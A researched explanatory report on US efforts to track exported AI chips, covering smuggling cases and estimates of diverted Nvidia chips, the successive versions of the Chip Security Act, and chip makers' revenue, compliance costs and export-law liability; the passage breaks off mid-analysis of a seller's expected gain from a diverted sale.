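# Industry opposition to tracking AI chips, and the economic interests behind it

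## What does tracking AI chips mean, and why do governments want it?

AI chips are processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models in data centres. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, such as the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. These rules require a government licence before listed goods may go to certain countries or users. Large numbers of the chips still appear to have reached China. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make sellers verify where their exported chips are. Chip makers and their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), have resisted it.

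Both sides of the debate use "tracking" to mean anything from a sales ledger to a switch that turns a chip off. What each measure could achieve depends on how chips travel from designer to user and how many leave the authorised route.

### From designer to renter

Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips in California, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), manufactures and packages them. The chips may then travel more than once as they go through several rounds of testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Next, a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus builds them into a machine with other companies' components. Even a server with only a few chips can be as big as a refrigerator and weigh more than a tonne, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the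 AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

The server maker may sell to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to whoever runs the data centre. That operator may be a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The chip's user is then a customer renting it, who may log in from another country.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says two features of this trade help smugglers. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made outside the United States, where American police have little reach. The designers also often don't sell directly to the end user, and each resale gives someone a chance to divert the goods.

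Nvidia mostly has no direct view of its chips beyond the server maker. In May 2025 it still said publicly that it could not track its products after sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Before a sale, it checks whether the customer has enough electricity to run the chips, where it is incorporated, who backs it and whether it has Chinese owners. Four Nvidia executives described these checks on a call, according to notes taken by Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Nvidia also requires buyers of high-end servers to certify how and where they will use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. But only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to a New York Times examination published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored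 warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. GZERO Media adds that the inspections often fell to local salespeople, who had an interest in protecting their sales.

### The controls and the agency behind them

The US first imposed limits on Nvidia's high-end chips in August 2022. That October, the Commerce Department extended controls to all chips above certain technical thresholds, and it tightened the controls in October 2023. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these rules, said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

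The US has since both tightened and loosened its export rules. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it relented in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. House committee records show that the US approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including the H200 and a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Blackwell chips have remained off limits. Whether a given chip in China is contraband therefore depends on its model, export date and paperwork.

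BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own confessions and visits to foreign buyers. Feldgoise thinks that these methods catch smugglers but cannot stop smuggling, and that the realistic goal is to break up the large rings. The agency has few people for the job, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls its resources "extremely constrained". In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information.

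Enforcement is weakest after a shipment arrives. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they have gone overseas, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters. The practical reason officials and legislators want location data is that a small enforcement staff cannot tell a suspicious data centre from an ordinary one, and so has little basis for choosing which to visit.

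### How a chip goes astray

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a country or user for which it was not authorised. Erich Grunewald, who studies the control of computing hardware at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer how it usually happens. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. The risk drops once the chips are in China, because Chinese law does not forbid their resale.

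Southeast Asia is the main transit point. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had become the world's third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Some of this demand comes from a real boom in data centres, many of which have Chinese tenants. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for those four countries and Brazil.

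In the largest American chip-smuggling prosecution, the Justice Department in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Supermicro, the general manager of its Taiwan office and a third man with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say that workers in the United States assembled the servers with Nvidia chips, the defendants had them sent through Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia, and others repackaged them there for China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. To satisfy inspectors, the conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the stickers off real servers and put them on dummies. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself, and the company says it cooperated, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported on the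 day of the charges.

Several of these techniques appear in other cases. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. A Texas ring allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company on goods worth $160 million. Four people charged in November 2025 had used a front called Janford Realtor and false shipping papers, according to court documents described in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million. One of the defendants had texted a request for a forklift. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued in 2025 that such machines were too heavy to smuggle.

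### How many chips

American prosecutors have brought about half a dozen cases. Those cases and press investigations have together exposed more than ten schemes, but any estimate of the total is partly guesswork.

Grunewald and Fist made the first serious attempt to estimate the size of China's market for controlled chips in 2024, in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). They found 132 listings for the chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, then built a model from the sellers' stated stock and press reports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* carried their figure forward into 2025.

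The most detailed estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. On the export side, Epoch listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, discounted each for the chance that it was false or that the chips never arrived, and scaled up the total to account for undetected schemes. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of known vendors by a plausible volume for each and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. It ran both calculations thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to the export side.

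Epoch reports its main results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed as the chips being counted. A Blackwell counts for more than one and an older A100 for less, so the total can differ a good deal from the number of chips. The table gives the three estimates as Epoch compares them, with the median first and the 90 per cent range in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
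|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

A figure of "over 450,000" chips in 2024 and 2025 has circulated in Washington, and Tavenner repeats it in the CSET interview without naming its source. The closest match is Epoch's median of 466,000 chips, since ChinaTalk's 452,000 counts H100-equivalents rather than chips. Either way, "over" is misleading because it presents the middle of a very wide range as a minimum.

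Epoch's range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much of the diversion outsiders have detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, with anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, and based the central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no direct evidence for chips. The agreement between the three estimates is also weaker support than it seems, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result and Epoch took much of its resale model from the same source.

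Epoch's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine tenths of which come from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Prosecutors explicitly say that servers worth $510 million of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment reached China, although they also allege that most of what the intermediary ordered went there. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States, and its entry is the gap between the number of GPUs it imported and the number Nvidia later counted at Megaspeed's sites. One of the best-supported entries, which rests on a plea deal, covers only 1,776 H100s.

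Two other pieces of evidence do not depend on the detection rate. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that chips worth more than $1 billion had entered China in about three months, while the H20 restriction was in force. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 24,000 chips, many of them Blackwells. The H20 ban pushed Chinese buyers towards the black market, so multiplying by four would not give a fair annual rate. Some of these chips may also be in servers covered by the Supermicro indictment. The other evidence comes from customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six, and Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with smuggling on a scale of $3 billion.

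In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found an "insignificant" diversion of controlled American products, tiny compared with the computing capacity that China already has, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. On a strict count this is defensible, because the $510 million of Supermicro servers comes to perhaps 30,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch's rate of conversion, or two to three per cent of the computing power that China had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025. If the allegations in Epoch's list are broadly right, however, the share is about a quarter, before counting any undetected schemes, so Nvidia's description holds only if both of the big cases largely collapse.

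Nvidia's position on chip smuggling has also changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

### Five measures under one name

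*Keeping sales records* is the oldest tracking measure. BIS already requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. But *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, finds that enforcement among resellers and distributors remains patchy. The November 2026 rule adds monthly reports on some shipments, listing the parties, product, quantity and date. Records show who bought a chip and what the buyer promised. In the Supermicro case, according to prosecutors, the papers recorded a real sale to a company in Southeast Asia.

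*Inspecting sites* means sending someone to check the chips in person. A good inspector can match serial numbers to machines and ask why racks are empty. But a visit covers only one site on one day, and a host warned in advance can deceive the inspector, as the dummy servers show. One $120 million order on Epoch's list was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's own staff, yet Epoch still counts its chips as smuggled.

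*Verifying location* means checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. This can be done by inspection, but people who argue about the Chip Security Act mostly mean a remote method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. The method is rough but can tell countries apart, and Fist claims only that BIS could use it to sort exported chips into those that are very likely in place and those that deserve a closer look. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for reporting which chips a customer has and where they are. US authorities have also secretly hidden tracking devices in selected shipments, a separate police tactic that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments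 Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses. Those devices follow a suspect crate and don't depend on the chip or its maker.

*Checking who rents* the chips addresses a problem that location data cannot detect. A GPU can sit where its licence says, in the Malaysian state of Johor for example, while a customer in Shenzhen uses it over the network. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global figure cited by The Korea Times, and ChinaTalk puts rented foreign capacity at two fifths of all the AI computing power available to China. If that is right, remote access may matter more than smuggling, and Epoch's estimates leave it out. For years most remote access was lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was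 not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November rule reversed much of that by requiring a licence for chips in any foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters now have to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers.

*Disabling chips remotely* is the most intrusive of the five, and the one critics most often assume the others include. A function that let someone other than the owner shut down a device remotely would be a kill switch. Nvidia has publicly rejected both kill switches and backdoors, meaning hidden or deliberate ways around an owner's control, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its products. Transformer points out that timing a signal requires neither. But locating chips and disabling them have been proposed together. In May 2025, Bill Foster, an Illinois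 Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters he wanted rules to locate chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, would require only the first. Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before it connects.

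## What would the Chip Security Act require of companies?

The Chip Security Act would require the secretary of commerce to write rules binding Nvidia and other companies, rather than regulate them directly. Companies' obligations would therefore depend on how specific Congress's instructions to the secretary are. The first version gave the secretary 180 days to require sellers to equip exported AI chips with a way to check their location. Later versions allow more methods, more time and much more discretion.

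As of 3 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, but had not released the agreed wording.

### The versions and where they stand

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later, with seven co-sponsors from both parties. A marked-up draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) from 15 July 2025 already contained most of the later concessions. It added inspections and company certifications as accepted methods, moved the deadline to one year, and introduced a waiver and a clause on kill switches.

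On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). In June Huizenga offered another revision as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House appears to have passed its defence bill without it, since Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that on 23 November the House-passed version had nothing comparable to the chip restrictions under discussion in the Senate.

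Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a July 2026 post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, listed the Chip Security Act as part of the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble for a single vote. By November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* described the Act as already part of the Senate version, while Kasanmascheff still called the Senate's chip curbs a proposed amendment. Both can be right if The Korea Times counted the package before senators had adopted it. These accounts describe the Senate provision's aim but don't give its wording, so they don't show how far it differs from Huizenga's June text.

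Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland that the bill had undergone "minimal changes", without saying from which version, and that the full defence package could appear within days. Eastland summarises the bill as requiring Commerce to mandate "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that the alternatives to tracking have survived. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

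Negotiators have handled the Chip Security Act together with two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. In the version Eastland describes, the AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling chips of Blackwell calibre to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it has provisions on remote access to chips in overseas data centres. As first introduced in the House, it would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, according to Kasanmascheff. The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives its full name as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. The bill would have American officials negotiate with allies over tighter limits on toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and then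 impose controls on foreign companies directly. Negotiators replaced its outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement for American permission.

### Which chips and which sales

The Chip Security Act covers products listed under certain numbers on the US export control list, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also covers functionally equivalent products, so renaming a chip would not exempt it. The June amendment narrows the list to products designed or marketed for data centres. This excludes gaming cards, however fast, ordinary central processors, and the switches that route traffic between machines.

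The requirement applies to exports to any foreign country, including allies. It also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a resale between two Malaysian companies could trigger it. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and so is a foundry such as TSMC, unless it also designs the chips.

The bill leaves a large gap because it does not require anyone to secure chips already installed overseas. The duty arises when someone exports or transfers a product, so an H100 that reached Johor in 2024 would come under the rules only if someone moved or sold it after they took effect.

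### What counts as securing a chip

The May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have required sellers to outfit each covered product with mechanisms "that implement location verification" before exporting it. The bill defined a mechanism as anything based on software, firmware (the software built into a device), hardware or physical security, and did not list examples.

The June amendment lists four routes, and any one of them could be enough if Commerce accepts it:

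- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to a server at a known place;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

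The second route suits large American cloud companies. A company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad, from operation through repair to disposal, could sign a statement vouching for them instead of installing trackers. The bill calls this statement an attestation, though engineers use that word for a signed message from the chip itself. The bill's conditions about control mention only American companies and their subsidiaries, so Commerce would have to decide what a "reliable" foreign company must prove.

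The first route resembles the inspections that Nvidia already requires of some buyers. Huizenga described the bill as "scaling up best security practices", according to Ripon Advance. But the dummy servers in the Supermicro case were allegedly built to get past this kind of check. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic", which could give an operator time to prepare. The wording allows Commerce to insist on surprise visits but does not require it to.

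In a less visible change, the mechanism no longer has to establish where the chip is, as in the first version, but whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". That means a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the secretary names. A method that can rule out China but cannot distinguish Malaysia from Thailand could therefore meet the later requirement, though it would fail the original one.

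The table sets out the main differences between the three versions whose wording is public.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for securing chips | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | The same |
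| Limit on the duty | Techniques feasible at enactment | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same techniques, as far as consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | On credible information of a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Whenever the mechanism fails to rule out diversion, after time to check | Commerce may require the March report or leave it out |
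| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The third row may be the most important. Under the June amendment, Commerce would begin an assessment on the day of enactment and report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it plans to propose. Those mechanisms must be technically feasible and cost-effective, and must preserve American technological leadership. The requirement on companies would extend only as far as Commerce's recommendations, so if the department disliked location checks, it could recommend little and still comply with the law.

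If the president signs the bill in the second half of December 2026 and the June timetable doesn't change, the report would be due in July 2027, draft rules in September, and the final rule in December. These are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion. It would have to explain how the rules work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

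### When a company must tell BIS

The reporting duty has changed twice, in opposite directions. The introduced bill would have required anyone holding an export licence or other authorisation to report promptly on obtaining "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A seller would need some positive evidence, though not certainty, and might never obtain any if it never looked.

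The committee reversed the burden of proof in the March text, which Rehman quotes. The final rule had to require a report whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, so a chip that stopped responding could trigger one. Companies would first get a "reasonable time" to check the chip or repair the mechanism. They need some such allowance because a few GPUs in a fleet of thousands are always down for repairs or maintenance.

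Three months later, Huizenga's amendment kept this language almost word for word, but it says the final rule "may include" the reporting requirement, whereas the committee's version required the rule to include it. The June text also omits the older duty to report credible information. Commerce could therefore write a rule that requires companies to secure their chips but leaves them with no duty under this Act to report any they find missing. Licence conditions and other export rules might still require them to report.

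All versions of the bill let Commerce verify where exported chips are and who owns them, and keep a register of their locations and users. The introduced bill let it demand information for the register only from holders of licences or other authorisations. The June amendment is broader on this point, extending the power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or distributing the chips. No version requires Commerce to keep the register, which Rehman considers a mistake because the records would help enforcement now and could help to verify a treaty later.

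### Kill switches, later upgrades and the waiver

Opponents who worry about remote disabling can point to the U.S. Senate bill of May 2025. It would have required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip is doing. Within two years of finishing the study, Commerce would have had to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate. The bill itself did not require a kill switch, but Commerce could have made a form of remote disabling compulsory without another vote in Congress.

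The June amendment removes both subjects from the list of things to study. It also says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area. The same clause covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, as well as location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A location check that uses circuits already on the chip would be acceptable.

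Under one clause, the Act cannot be read as requiring companies to install a kill switch, but the clause does not ban kill switches. Another line preserves whatever enforcement powers the Commerce Department has under other laws. The stricter licensing requirement that Foster plans would need new legislation or some other source of authority.

Two years after enactment, and then annually for three more years, Commerce would have to assess whether better mechanisms were worth adopting. It would have to weigh their effect on performance, the new vulnerabilities they might introduce and what it would cost a smuggler to defeat them at scale. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the Act passes. They might never arrive, because the secretary "may" require them but would not have to. As an inducement to companies, Commerce would also have to report whether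 chips with security mechanisms could be exported to more countries or under looser controls.

The original bill had no waiver. The July 2025 draft allowed one only after Commerce had tried extending American controls to foreign-made chips, and with seven days' notice to Congress. To grant a waiver under the June amendment, the secretary would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The secretary would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A reluctant secretary would find it much easier to write modest recommendations at the start than to meet this standard.

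The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version of the bill would require only ten more full-time employees at BIS and $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. It also finds that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which such mandates attract special attention. That estimate covers the cost of answering Commerce's requests for information, but not the cost of building or running the security mechanisms, because CBO does not count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

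### A worked example: 500 silent GPUs

Suppose the June text becomes law unchanged and the final rule is in force. A data centre in Malaysia buys 5,000 GPUs, and some months later 500 of them stop responding.

The November 2026 rule on Malaysia would require the seller to get a licence before shipping. The seller would also have to secure the chips by a method that Commerce accepts for that country and buyer. Chips can "stop responding" only if that method is pinging. If Commerce had accepted inspections, nobody might notice missing chips until the next visit, and the bill sets no interval between visits. If Commerce had accepted signed statements, missing chips would come to light when the responsible company next had to account for all 5,000.

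The seller would first try to find out why the 500 GPUs had gone silent. The cause could be a power fault, a changed firewall setting, boards awaiting repair, or diversion to China. The seller would have a reasonable time to ask for serial numbers and repair records or to send someone to look. If it still could not rule out diversion to a destination of concern, it would have to report to BIS, provided that Commerce's rule included the reporting duty. Under the bill as introduced, the silence alone would probably not have counted as credible information, and the seller could have waited for better evidence.

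*The operator* has no reporting duty of its own under the bill's text, though Commerce could give it one. BIS could demand information from it as a company involved in guarding or overseeing the chips. Refusing would violate American export law, which carries civil and criminal penalties. Those penalties are hard to impose on a Malaysian company with no American business, so the seller's contract and the prospect of losing future shipments would probably give it more reason to comply.

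BIS could ask for records, check the location itself or send an officer. The Act does not require it to do any of these things, or to respond to a report by any deadline. The Act also does not provide for switching off the missing GPUs.

The Commerce Department would have to settle most of the details that determine how the requirements work in practice. The bill does not specify how often a chip must respond, how many missed responses count as a failure or how long a "reasonable time" is. It also leaves open whether the designer, the server maker or the reseller must file the report. Whichever company must file would have to build the system, while the others would only have to cooperate with it.

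Suppose the seller traces all 500. It finds 300 in a repair depot and 200 in the racks of another Malaysian company, which bought them without permission. Under the May 2025 bill, the seller would have to report the 200 at once, because they are in the wrong place and with the wrong user. Under the June amendment, the reporting clause would not apply to them, because the seller has confirmed that they are not in a destination of concern. The unauthorised sale may still have broken other export rules.

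## What do chip makers stand to gain or lose?

Chips smuggled to China can account for only a small part of Nvidia's income, because the company earns so much from lawful buyers. Its revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Data-centre products brought in 93 per cent of this revenue. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8 per cent, and its net profit was $65.3 billion.

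Location verification could affect these earnings in three ways. A seller may lose sales to buyers who meant to divert the chips, and it has to pay for the system. It could also face more legal liability, because it learns more about where its products go, and under American export law a company's liability often depends on what it knew.

### Where the revenue comes from

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in that quarter. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. Sales to these other customers nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 71 per cent. The neoclouds and little-known firms that appear in smuggling cases are not hyperscalers, so suspicion falls mostly on the faster-growing part of Nvidia's business. Nvidia doesn't publish its market share, and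 outside estimates depend on whether they count the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use.

China was once a much larger customer. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other newly restricted destinations had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In the following quarter it sold some H20s elsewhere, for a benefit of $180 million, but none to China, according to Fortune's *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street expectations* (2025). Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described its data-centre chip sales to China in the quarter to October 2025 as "essentially nil".

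A year later some of that business had come back. Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the quarter to October 2026. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue. Nvidia had left sales of data-centre chips in China out of its forecast for the quarter, and it has since stopped selling the H200 there. Huang has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 earnings call. That would be roughly a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its current rate.

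AMD has less to lose than Nvidia in absolute terms. It warned in April 2025 that the restrictions on its chip for China could lead to charges of up to about $800 million, less than a fifth of Nvidia's. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced a plan to let both companies sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

The Chip Security Act, unlike the AI Overwatch Act, would not directly touch any of these lawful sales.

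### The sales and the costs at stake

The Supermicro servers that prosecutors say reached China work out at about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 comes to about $11 billion. Part of that money went to server makers and middlemen. Nvidia (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025. The top of Epoch's range, about $27 billion over two years, is just over half that amount.

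If tracking stopped all chip diversion, Nvidia would lose at most a few per cent of its sales, and only if nobody else bought those chips.

Compliance costs are also modest for a company of Nvidia's size. A programme costing $1 billion a year, an invented and probably high figure, would take about 0.4 per cent of Nvidia's profit at the current rate. The cost would be a bigger burden for AMD or a start-up, because much of the work of designing a verification system is the same whether a company ships ten thousand chips or ten million. Sellers would also have to respond to false alarms, which increase with the number of chips in use.

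### What the law counts as knowledge

A company that ships controlled chips to China without a licence has broken the rules whatever it believed. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, which sets out punishments for export offences, requires proof that someone acted "willfully" only in criminal cases. But if a company lawfully sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia and the owner later sends them to China, most of the seller's legal risk depends on what it knew. The law forbids anyone to sell, finance or service an item "with knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

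The export regulations define knowledge of a circumstance to include not only certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them. This test is still narrower than one based on carelessness. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition, but its 2025 settlements still quote the older wording.

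Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, exporters must look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest the goods are going to the wrong place or user. Examples include a buyer with little business background, a buyer who pays cash for something very expensive, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. If there are no red flags, the exporter may rely on what the customer has told it and has no general duty to verify the answers. If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire, and if the answers don't resolve the suspicion, it must drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

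Two further instructions are relevant to tracking. Exporters must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods will end up. BIS can also treat one employee's knowledge as the whole company's, so a firm cannot protect itself by keeping bad news from its lawyers.

In May 2025, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added a list of eleven warning signs for the trade in advanced chips. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 export controls, a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run what it ordered, and a cloud company that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also advises sellers to check whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, and recommends data centre visits or independent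 audits.

Two months later, a case against Cadence Design Systems showed how broadly the government would apply the knowledge standard. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was buying under another name. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on NYU's compliance blog, describes the evidence. The customer's address closely matched one on the Chinese university's campus. Local sales staff used the cover name and the university's name together, technicians installed hardware at university sites, and finance staff could find no trace of the customer online. No one alleged that Cadence's single export-control officer knew any of this, but BIS combined what different employees knew and concluded that the company had reason to know. A written assurance from the customer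 did not protect Cadence from liability.

A location system would constantly produce facts of the same kind. In the earlier example, the 500 GPUs in Malaysia that stopped responding would be a red flag. The seller would have to inquire, and it would take a legal risk with every further sale to that customer until it had an explanation. If it learned that the chips were in China, it could not repair or update them without permission.

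A company without such a tracking system may never receive the warning. BIS's guidance forbids cutting off information that arrives in the normal course of business, but without red flags it does not require anyone to seek more. Declining to build a tracker is therefore probably not self-blinding, but building one and ignoring its alerts almost certainly would be. This gives sellers a reason to resist tracking that has little to do with the system's price and that no company is likely to give in public.

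The same information can also protect a seller. A company that can document where its chips are can better answer investigators, and the law allows officials to reduce the civil penalty for a company that discloses its violation and cooperates. An early alert also lets the seller cut off a customer that is diverting chips before more money is involved. Whether the information helps or hurts a seller overall depends on how many of its customers are diverting chips, so a company confident that few are should want the system.

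### When would a diverted sale pay?

The temptation to sell to a buyer who will divert the chips depends partly on how the seller's profit compares with the penalty. Nvidia's gross margin is close to 75 per cent, so this comparison assumes that the seller keeps 70 per cent of the sale's value after costs. According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty as of January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For any large order, the maximum is twice the order's value.

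If p is the chance that the seller has to pay the maximum penalty, its expected gain is 0.7V − 2pV. A seller that cared only about expected gain would take the order unless it thought p was above 35 per cent.

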